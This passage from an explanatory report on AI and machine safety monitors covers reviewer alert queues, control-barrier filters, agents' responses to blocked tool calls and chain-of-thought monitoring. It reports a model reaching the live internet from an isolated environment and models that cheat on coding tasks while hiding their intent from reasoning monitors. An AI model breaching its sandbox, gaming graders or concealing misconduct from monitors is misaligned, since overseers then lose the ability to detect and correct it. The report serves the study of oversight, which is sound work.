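where load is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Suppose reviews take five minutes on average and the damage becomes permanent unless someone opens the alert within 30 minutes. The monitor still detects 95% of harmful cases.

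| Reviewer's load | Alerts per hour | Average wait | Alerts that wait more than 30 minutes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 5 minutes | 2% | 93% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 20 minutes | 24% | 72% |
| 95% | 11.4 | 1.6 hours | 70% | 28% |
| 99% | 11.9 | 8.3 hours | 93% | 6% |

Raising a reviewer's load from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more alerts, but coverage falls from 72% to 28%. Several reviewers who share one queue can work at a higher load before waits become long, but waits still rise steeply as the load approaches 100%. Keeping reviewers busy all the time therefore reduces the protection they provide.

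There is some evidence that review teams get overloaded. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare monitoring AI agents with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. This is only an analogy, and the article gives no figures for teams that review agents. But Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest that agents may be harder to monitor. If an agent that signs up bank customers triggers an alert, the reviewer may have to decide whether it made a defensible judgment or discriminated against someone, which takes knowledge of banking as well as speed.

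#### What companies do about the backlog

An overloaded company can tell its reviewers to work faster. At two minutes per alert, the weekly work in the example falls from 840 hours to about 340. But a reviewer who dismisses every alert unread will be right 99% of the time, so hurried reviewers may come close to doing this. If they wrongly dismiss one real alert in five, they stop 76 harmful cases instead of 95.

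The company can also raise the monitor's threshold so that it alerts only on stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.2% and detection from 95% to 80%. Alerts fall to about 2,080 and the work to about 170 hours, but the monitor misses 20 harmful cases instead of 5.

This may still be the right choice. The reviewer in the last row of the table was busy 99% of the time. With the looser threshold, the load falls to about 20%, and the reviewer attends to almost every alert within 30 minutes. Coverage rises from 6% to about 80%, even though the monitor detects fewer harmful cases. A test of the monitor alone would show only that it had become worse.

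A company may loosen the threshold too far because it sees the false alarms but not the misses. Reviewers deal with about 105 false alarms for each real one and complain about them. A harmful case that triggers no alarm never enters the queue, and the company may learn of it only from the damage. Uber's engineers had a similar problem, because needless braking would have been obvious on every test drive, while the harm from a one-second wait became obvious only in a real emergency. A company that loosens a threshold or adds a delay therefore needs to measure what it loses, for example by having reviewers examine a random sample of cases that raised no alarm.

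Reviewing the most dangerous alerts first can help without changing the threshold. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, since an agent that summarizes meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. A company might reserve one reviewer for the agents that can do permanent damage and keep that reviewer's load, as measured in the table, at 50%. The other alerts would wait longer, but fewer of them would be urgent. This works only if the company knows in advance which agents can do serious harm.

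#### Response times at OpenAI

Few companies publish how quickly they respond to alarms about their own agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

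If both steps took their full target time, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitoring system flagged its activity, plus any time it was active before then. Actual times may be shorter or longer than the targets.

The second limit deals with one cause of long delays. In an ordinary queue, the agent keeps working while its alert waits. Under OpenAI's rule, the activity is supposed to stop if the responders remain unsure, so uncertainty can't prolong a hazard indefinitely. But some false alarms will then interrupt harmless work, which could increase the pressure to loosen the threshold.

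OpenAI has also given response times for a real case. It published an account of its monitoring, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, in October 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company said that a model had reached the live internet in September from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review it three minutes later. Business Today reports the same times and adds that the team could investigate while the training run was still underway.

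This was well within the 30-minute target, but it is a single case that the company chose to describe. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would still take 108 actions in 18 minutes, before anyone looked. Responders have plenty of time to stop an agent that needs several hours to find and attack another company's computers. But even a response within a minute is too late if the agent can delete a database with one command, so the software has to hold that command until the check is complete.

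## When interventions disturb the system being protected

Even a timely intervention changes what the primary system does next. For example, a car's controller reads the car's speed and position many times a second. If a safety filter brakes, the next reading shows a slower car, and the controller may respond by accelerating, which makes the filter brake again. The controller and the filter form a feedback loop that can behave in ways neither part shows when tested alone.

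### Two rules for intervening

The Simplex architecture hands control from the primary controller to a fallback by a switching rule. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give a rule that, in slightly simplified notation, reads:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C_S, and u_act = u_b otherwise

- x is the machine's current state, such as its position and speed.
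- u_des is the command that the primary controller proposes, and u_b is the fallback's command.
- u_act is the command that the machine receives.
- φ(x, u_des) is the predicted state one time step later if the machine carries out the proposed command.
- C_S is the safe set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

A control-barrier filter adjusts the command instead of replacing the controller. It uses a safety function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and chooses the command u that solves this problem:

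minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The first part keeps the command as close as possible to the proposed one. The second part limits how fast the safety function h may fall. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h, so h may fall quickly while the machine is far from danger but not at all once it reaches the edge of the safe region. The filter uses a model of the machine to calculate dh/dt as ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u). Here ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest, f is how the state changes without any command, and g is how the command changes it.

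Take a car at distance d from a wall, driving toward it at speed v. The engineers allow for a wet road, so the filter assumes braking of only 4 meters per second squared. The car then needs v²/8 meters to stop, and its safety function is the margin that remains:

h = d − v²/8

If u is the car's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −v − vu/4. With α(h) = h, measured per second, the condition becomes

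u ≤ 4 × (h/v − 1)

The table shows what this allows at 20 meters per second.

| Distance from the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | 4 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

If a controller tries to hold its speed, the filter does not intervene until 70 meters from the wall, then brakes gradually. Under the switching rule, the controller would keep full control until about 50 meters, and the fallback would then brake as hard as possible.

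### Chattering

Suppose the road is actually dry, so the fallback brakes at 8 meters per second squared, twice what the filter assumes. The software applies the switching rule every 0.1 seconds, and the primary controller always keeps the car at its current speed. At 20 meters per second, each step under the primary controller reduces the margin by 2 meters. Each step under the fallback adds about 2 meters, because the stopping distance the filter calculates shrinks twice as fast as the distance to the wall.

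If the car starts with a margin of 3 meters, the first step leaves 1 meter. A second step would make the margin negative, so the fallback brakes, and the margin returns to about 3 meters. The rule now passes the primary controller's command again, and the cycle repeats. This rapid switching between the primary controller and the fallback is called chattering.

Engineers can stop the repeated switching by making the fallback keep control for longer. One way is to use two thresholds, so that the fallback takes over when the margin would become negative but gives control back only when the margin reaches, say, 10 meters. Another is to require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum dwell time, such as half a second. The table shows the car from 53 meters away until it stops.

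| Rule for returning control | Changes of control | Time until the car stops | Distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 49 | 5.3 s | 0.1 m |
| Two thresholds (0 and 10 m) | 5 | 4.3 s | 5.8 m |
| At least 0.5 s in fallback | 9 | 5.2 s | 1.2 m |

All three rules keep the car from hitting the wall, but the first switches the brakes on and off about five times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chattering, may wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, prevents chattering by continuing its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

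The remedies reduce performance. With two thresholds, the car stops almost 6 meters from the wall and stays there, because a stationary car can't increase its margin to the 10 meters it needs for release. It could therefore never deliver a load 2 meters from the wall. A release threshold that falls as the car slows would solve this, but would cause more switching near the end.

A cautious safe set also reduces performance. On the dry road, the fallback first took over 50 meters from the wall, although the car could have held 20 meters per second until it was 25 meters away. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss by preparing several safe sets in advance and choosing among them according to current conditions. A proof of safety doesn't limit the loss. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note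 in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that a decision module could reject every new command and still satisfy their definition of correctness.

It is less clear whether control-barrier filters also chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say that the filters' smooth adjustments eliminate chattering, while Jäger and colleagues list it as a main drawback, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right in the car example. At 20 meters per second, an error of half a meter in the measured distance changes the permitted acceleration by only 0.1 meters per second squared. At 2 meters per second, the same error changes it by 1 meter per second squared. The filter's formula is smooth, but it amplifies sensor noise when the car is slow and close to the wall.

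### Deadlock

A filter can also stop a machine permanently when neither the controller nor the filter is faulty. Suppose a small robot can move in any direction and always heads straight for its goal. A round pillar of radius 1 meter stands directly between them, with its center 3 meters from the goal. When the robot reaches the pillar, the controller's command points straight into it. The filter has to remove all motion toward the pillar, which leaves no motion at all, so the robot stays stopped 4 meters from its goal.

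Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove exactly where this happens. For a robot like this one, with a filter that treats all directions alike, it gets stuck at a point x other than its goal if and only if

h(x) = 0 and u_des = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0

In words, the robot has to be at the edge of the safe set, and the proposed command has to point directly out of it. The proof has two short parts:

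1. At such a point, the filter permits only commands that don't reduce h. The permitted command closest to one that points straight out is zero, so the robot stops.
2. If the filter has stopped the robot, h is no longer changing, so dh/dt = 0. A filter that is changing the command always uses the limit fully, so dh/dt = −α(h). Then α(h) = 0, which is true only at the edge.

These points don't depend on which valid safety function or which α the engineers choose for the same safe set. Making the filter more or less cautious near the pillar therefore doesn't remove the stuck point.

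For systems whose state has two dimensions, Mestres and colleagues also show that a bounded obstacle always creates an odd number of stuck points, and therefore at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, which a robot reaches only from particular starting positions. A robot that arrives slightly to one side of the pillar slides around it, so in practice sensor noise will usually free a stuck robot. But some obstacles also create stable stuck points, which attract the robot from a whole region. Their paper gives an example of an obstacle with an inward bend that creates stable stuck points with every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

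A planner with information about the obstacle can choose a route around it, so that the filter no longer has to override the controller. The engineers also need to measure whether the robot reaches its destination, because a test that counts only collisions would give the stuck robot a perfect score.

### When no safe command exists

A control-barrier filter can choose a safe command only if one exists. Hobbs and colleagues write that in every state of the safe set, at least one command within the machine's physical limits must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h). Where no such command exists, the filter's problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

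For the car, the filter never calls for braking of more than 4 meters per second squared while the margin is positive. The requirement therefore holds as long as the brakes can deliver that much. If an icy road limits them to 2 meters per second squared, the car needs 100 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, but the filter doesn't start braking until 70 meters from the wall. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 11 meters per second.

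If the filter has the correct braking limit but an outdated safety function, the solver will report that there is no solution once the formula requires more than 2. If the braking limit is also wrong, the filter will keep finding solutions that the brakes can't carry out. The second case is harder for engineers to notice because the filter reports no error.

A badly chosen safety function can make the problem unsolvable even with unlimited braking force. If the function is the distance d alone, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration u. At 20 meters per second and 10 meters from the wall, the condition requires −20 ≥ −10, which is false, and no command can change either number at that moment. The function has to include the stopping distance so that the filter can act in time.

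The software also needs a way to respond when the solver fails. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller, which can brake fully when an error message would otherwise leave the car with no new command, though it can't prevent an unavoidable crash.

### Filters that conflict

Two filters can each have a safe command available even when no command satisfies both. Suppose the car has one filter for the wall ahead and another for a truck close behind. The first requires braking at 4 meters per second squared or more. The second forbids braking at more than 3, because the truck would then hit the car. No command meets both limits, even though each filter works correctly on its own.

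*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a general test for whether filters' conditions are compatible, meaning that some command satisfies them all. Each condition has the form c + d · u ≥ 0, where u is the command and c and d depend on the current state. The conditions are compatible if and only if, whenever their left-hand sides are added with nonnegative weights that make u cancel out, the sum is zero or more.

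For the car, the two conditions are −4 − u ≥ 0 and 3 + u ≥ 0. Adding them cancels u and leaves −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no command can satisfy both. Conversely, a standard result about linear inequalities guarantees that a command exists whenever no such contradiction can be found.

The test covers one state at a time, but engineers need compatibility in every state the machine may reach. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes this larger problem for machines with limited actuators. Engineers still need to check compatibility even if they design each filter cautiously. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) presents a method for designing the filters one at a time under more conservative assumptions, but reports that a controller that must satisfy them all may still find no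 solution at some points.

Hobbs and colleagues describe such a conflict in aviation. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the area it must stay inside. If separate filters handle the two dangers and the system deals with the more critical one first, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. An integrated filter could look for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

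Ordering the filters by priority makes the outcome predictable but doesn't remove the conflict. The software from Ravaioli and colleagues can run filters in sequence, each correcting the previous one's output, with the most important filter last. If the wall filter came last, the car would brake at 4 meters per second squared and the truck would hit it. That may be less harmful than hitting the wall, but the engineers should decide in advance which collision to avoid.

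Averaging two commands can be worse than following either one. Some systems blend the primary controller's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the other steers 10 degrees right, a car that weights them equally drives straight into it.

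### Interventions that create hazards

A needless intervention can be dangerous even when it moves the machine toward a state that the filter classifies as safe. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second when its filter misclassifies a plastic bag as an obstacle and brakes at 8 meters per second squared. Another car is following 20 meters behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first while moving 12 meters per second (43 km/h) faster. If the filter had started by braking at 2 meters per second squared, the gap would have shrunk by only about 2 meters before the driver reacted.

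A minimum dwell time makes false alarms of this kind worse. A false alarm that lasts one step of 0.1 seconds takes 0.8 meters per second off the car's speed. If the car has to stay in fallback for at least half a second, the same alarm takes off 4 meters per second. Engineers have to consider both chattering and following traffic when they choose the dwell time.

Some interventions are dangerous because of what the machine is doing at the time. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery during landing or aerial refueling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the maneuver. A pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues mention robots that are attached to each other. A rapid movement that would be safe for a robot on its own may damage one or both of them.

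An intervention can also leave the primary system in a situation that was rare in its training data. A neural network trained to drive on recordings of smooth journeys may have few examples of restarting after an emergency stop at an angle to the lane. If it then outputs a poor command, the filter has to intervene again. If each intervention leads to another with probability p, the average chain contains 1/(1 − p) interventions, counting the first, which is 1.25 at p = 0.2 and 10 at p = 0.9.

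Mehmood and colleagues prove that their filter never overrides the primary controller, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that the controller gives a recoverable command in every state the system encounters. Testing the controller alone covers only the states it reaches without help. Developers can also train the controller with the filter on, but this introduces other problems.

### What language-model agents do after a block

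A filter on a software agent usually refuses a tool call outright. The agent then reads the refusal and decides what to do next, so the wording can affect whether the agent meets the missing requirement, repeats the call, or gives up.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured these responses on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Their filter checked every tool call against a set of formal rules. They tested five versions of the Qwen language model, from very small to medium-sized, without the filter, with a filter that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and with one whose notice also included the broken rule and a hint. Each arrangement covered 1,390 attempts.

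| | No filter | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that changed data | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out within the rules | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The filter blocked every call that its rules forbade. But with bare refusals, agents completed about 53 fewer tasks than without the filter, a statistically significant difference. They also kept repeating blocked calls. One small model made 271 of them for only 141 different actions.

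The explanations helped agents recover, but only modestly. More than 90% of blocked actions still never went ahead in a permitted form, though the rules prohibited some of them in any form. The task completion rate was 2 percentage points higher with explanations than with bare refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with explanations. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals, it never received a refusal when explanations were enabled, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

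Repeated calls also affect the people who monitor the agents. If every blocked call raised an alert, reviewers would have received 983 alerts about 620 actions. The explanations reduced the number of alerts by 27%, which would shorten an overloaded review queue without loosening any rule.

#### Why agents repeat themselves

Weak agents tend to repeat failed actions even when no filter is involved. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small language models solved 42% of their tasks, and 31% of their failed actions exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same attempt. Telling the agents not to repeat failed calls did not reduce the repetition. The study used only 24 tasks, and none of the failures were caused by a filter, so the figures may not apply to blocked calls.

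Its explanation is still useful. A language model chooses its next action based on the text it is given. If that text hasn't changed after a failure, the model will probably choose the same action again, and quoting the failed call makes that call more prominent. The paper recommends adding information other than the failed call. A hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange" does this.

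*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a filter that suggests a specific permitted step. For example, if a company's travel rules require an agent to check the distance before booking a train, and the agent tries to book first, the filter blocks the booking and proposes the distance check. The filter also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and prevents it from ending the task while any remain, until it reaches a limit on the number of calls.

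They compared MENTOR with three filters that lacked such guidance. In one set of 47 tasks, the model Gemma 4 completed 51% correctly in all five attempts without a filter. It completed 72% with MENTOR and 62%, 47% and 28% with the other filters. In a set of 57 retail tasks, the figures were 16% without a filter, 40% with MENTOR and 19% to 21% with the others. The standard errors are as high as 7 percentage points, so the difference between 62% and 72% may be due to chance, but the drop from 51% to 28% and MENTOR's gain on retail tasks are harder to explain that way. The researchers attribute much of the other filters' weakness to agents that kept repeating blocked calls.

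Advice helps only if the agent can follow it. Llama 3.1, an older model, sometimes failed to act on MENTOR's suggestions. It did better when the software also changed the probabilities of its next words to rule out forbidden calls and favor useful ones. This resembles the control-barrier filter, which adjusts a command before the machine carries it out.

Sankar and colleagues tested a closer equivalent, a program that searches for a small change that would make a blocked call permissible. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, because the researchers ran the search afterward. When an agent made the same correction on its own, it completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. In attempts where the agent was performing better,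 it may have been more likely both to find the correction and to complete the task, so this doesn't show that supplying corrections would help as much.

#### When blocking costs little or a great deal

Filters don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a personal assistant completed 70% of its errands without guardrails and 71% with them. The guardrails reduced completion in only one recurring case.

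How much a filter disrupts legitimate work depends largely on whether the task needs the actions it blocks. Sankar and colleagues also tested a policy that let agents read data but not change it. The policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, legitimate success stayed at about 75%. Elsewhere, attacks failed partly because the policy stopped nearly all useful work, so the low attack success rate overstates how well a more practical policy would protect against attacks.

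Developers can limit retries so that a blocked agent doesn't keep retrying indefinitely. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a filter for agents that operate a computer through its screen, which allows at most two revised proposals after the first. The filter in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) blocks the call permanently when the retries run out and sends a person the full history. The person can then finish the task or correct the filter, if the alert doesn't wait too long in a queue.

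#### Tasks that stop halfway

A task that stops partway can do more harm than one that never starts, but success rates don't distinguish between them. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move her to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and the filter then blocks the new one because the fare is above a limit. The customer is left without a flight, even though the filter judged both actions correctly.

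A related problem arises when the outcome of a call is unknown. If a payment times out and the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice. The filter from Sankar and colleagues records each permitted call before it runs and blocks a single-use action from running again while its outcome is unknown.

To prevent half-finished tasks, a filter has to account for what comes after the next call, just as a car's filter has to account for stopping distance. MENTOR counts a call as safe only if the agent could still complete the task within the rules afterward. If those rules covered the fare limit and MENTOR already had the new fare, it could block the cancellation itself. It can't predict every change, such as a fare increase between the two calls. The agent can reduce that risk by booking the new flight before it cancels the old one, so that a block leaves the customer with her original booking.

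## When training and data adapt to the monitor

A blocked agent may change its next action within seconds, while training can change the agent itself over weeks. If developers train a primary system while a filter or monitor is running, the system learns whatever earns reward under those conditions, which may include relying on the filter for safety or hiding misconduct from the monitor. The monitor can also change, because developers may retrain it on cases it has already classified. Ordinary retraining can accidentally reduce a monitor's coverage, but here the monitor itself influences what is learned in training.

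### Training a controller with its safety filter

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy proposes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training gradually makes high-reward actions more likely. Developers can run a safety filter during training, deployment or both.

Suppose a policy is learning to drive a car quickly to a line just in front of a wall, and the filter always brakes in time. Many learning algorithms require the software to record the action that the policy proposed, together with the state and reward that followed. If the policy proposes full acceleration and the filter brakes instead, the software records full acceleration followed by a perfect stop. The policy may therefore learn to accelerate all the way, which works while the filter is active but would drive the car into the wall without it.

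| Filter in training | Filter in deployment | What the policy learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | To work with the filter's corrections | Everything depends on a correct, working filter |
| Yes | No | Possibly to leave safety to the filter | Both safety and skill may disappear |
| No | Yes | To act without corrections | Frequent interventions that the policy can't handle well |

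In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested all three arrangements on a small drone. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the course, so it could not follow the course exactly without breaking them. At each of 250 steps it earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how close it was to its target position. The filter used a model of the drone to look 0.4 seconds ahead and check that a safe path remained.

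When the researchers trained with the filter, they started every attempt from a state that the filter could keep safe. They also subtracted a penalty for corrections:

training reward = task reward − α × ‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

A larger α pushes the policy more strongly toward proposing actions that need no correction. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The scores below exclude all penalties.

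| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

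The policy trained with the filter at α = 1 scored highest with the filter on, but lost 85% of that score when the researchers removed it. This dependence is especially dangerous if the filter fails open, because a drone whose filter breaks in flight loses its protection and most of its ability to fly the course at the same time.

Raising α to 10 removed the average loss, but the scores without the filter then varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50. Every version also broke the limits when it flew without the filter. A good score without the filter therefore doesn't show that the policy has learned to be safe.

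Adding the filter only at deployment lowered the first policy's score by about 22 points. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the policy had earned points by flying outside the limits. But a policy trained with the filter scored 14 points more than the first policy under the same limits, so at least 14 of the 22 points came from the mismatch between policy and filter. The mismatch also made the flight jerkier, with the drone's commands changing more than twice as fast as those of the policy trained at α = 1. The researchers link these rapid changes to chattering.

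Training with the filter gave only a small advantage over the best policy that trained without one (214.1 compared with 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14). The stronger argument for the filter is safety during training, since a real drone that broke its limits on two-thirds of its training steps might be destroyed before training ended. The filtered policies also needed fewer steps to learn, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

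Tests on a real drone gave similar results. With the filter on, the policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, and the one trained with the filter at α = 1 scored 316.1. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty of 1 for each violation scored 311.7, so the penalty alone again produced much of the gain. Each policy made only five flights.

### Why a filter need not reduce performance

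*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter doesn't have to lower the best achievable performance, though engineers often assume it does. The result holds when the comparison is with other policies that always stay safe.

Their proof concerns the largest set of states from which the machine can stay safe forever. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the machine in that set. A perfect filter φ receives the state s and the proposed action a, and meets two conditions:

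1. φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the policy proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever the proposed action is already safe.

Because of the first condition, no proposal can lead to an unsafe action. Because of the second, the policy can have any safe action carried out by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action:

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

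Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Since the two sides are equal in every state, the best total reward with the filter equals the best that any policy can get while always staying safe.

The theorem also assumes that every training attempt starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. It also requires deployment to use the same filter as training. The drone's loss of 22 points doesn't contradict the theorem, because that policy had trained without the filter.

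The theorem also guarantees nothing about how a policy behaves without its filter. A policy that accelerates toward a wall and relies on the filter to brake may be optimal in the theorem's sense.

Real filters can fail either condition. A filter that lets some unsafe actions through fails the first, and if those actions earn more reward, the policy will tend to learn them during training. An overly cautious filter fails the second because it blocks some safe actions, which the policy cannot carry out however much it is trained.

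Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly in a circle inside four walls. The car had at least 40 sensor readings, too many for them to calculate a perfect filter, so they used two approximations:

- One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with either of the two methods that trained without a filter.
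- The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback for up to 100 steps, and allowed the action only if the car could come safely to a stop. It let no violations through in five training runs of each task.

Policies trained with either filter finished with scores at least as high as those trained without one. The stopping test ensures the first condition if the simulation is accurate, but it doesn't ensure the second. The filter may reject an action because its own fallback couldn't recover from it, even though a better fallback could.

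### Learned filters that are only roughly right

Two studies from 2026 used learned filters on harder problems. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a game in which one tried to reach a line and the other tried to stop it. A robot immediately lost if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained policies by four methods that discourage violations without a filter, then added a learned filter at deployment. The table gives the simulation results.

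| Training without the filter | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the attempt at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Budget for violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

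Three of the four policies won fewer games with the filter, and the most successful one was no safer with it. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct. The policy that trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and avoided violations in 87.9%.

The size of the loss is uncertain because the first method's win rate varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs. In a second version of the game, where both robots tried to score, adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 points and made all four policies safer. A late filter may therefore do much more harm in some tasks than in others.

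Even when trained with the filter, the best policy committed a violation in about one game in eight. The theorem for perfect filters does not apply to such a system, and Wu and colleagues describe guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained the filter and the policy side by side in *FAITH*. On a simulated car that circled between walls, the policy scored 19.20 and every test run was safe. When the policy did not train through the filter, the score fell to 8.96 and 1.6% of the runs were unsafe. The researchers suggest that such a policy proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the filter's training data and make a good filter harder to learn.

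Another experiment tested weaker filters. An object on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the center, but it earned the most reward 2 units away. The filter was trained both to leave actions unchanged and to keep the object safe. With the usual weight on safety, the object stayed within the limits in every run where that was possible. With half that weight, it did so in 99.99% of runs. With a quarter, it did so in 0.01% of runs and earned more reward.

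So gradually weakening the filter had almost no effect until safety collapsed. On the car task, the same reduction to a quarter lowered the share of safe runs only to 95%. A developer who tests a weak filter on one task may learn little about how it would perform on another where unsafe actions earn more reward. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of their controller, because its filter only approximates a perfect one.

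### Reward that depends on what the monitor reads

A language model can adapt to a monitor in a similar way. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought was much more effective than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting the company tested.

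The company defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a change in how the agent writes can make the monitor's predictions less accurate.

Training can cause such a change. During reinforcement learning, a second language model, called a grader, may score the model's work. If the grader also sees the model's reasoning and gives a low score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can score higher by cheating less or by mentioning it less. The table shows a possible result for a monitor that detects cheating only when the reasoning mentions it.

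| Per 1,000 coding tasks | Cheating | Cheating that the monitor detects | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After training | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Cheating has fallen by only 20%, and undetected cheating is six times as common. But alarms have fallen by 78%, so the company may think it has nearly solved the problem. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's 2025 conclusion that direct pressure on a model's reasoning can cause it to hide its intent without ending all of its misbehavior.

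To notice this, a company needs a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on the model's reasoning. Some of OpenAI's monitorability tests provide one. In certain coding tasks, for example, testers can reliably tell from the model's actions whether it cheated, then check whether the monitor predicted it.

#### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Companies can create this pressure without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI found that graders had access to the reasoning of several recent models during parts of their training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the company's account before publication. According to its report, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4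 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples.

The scan showed that graders could see the reasoning, but not whether this had changed the models. OpenAI therefore looked for an effect in several ways:

- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
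- It measured monitorability over the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. The properties it measured did not change, although all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

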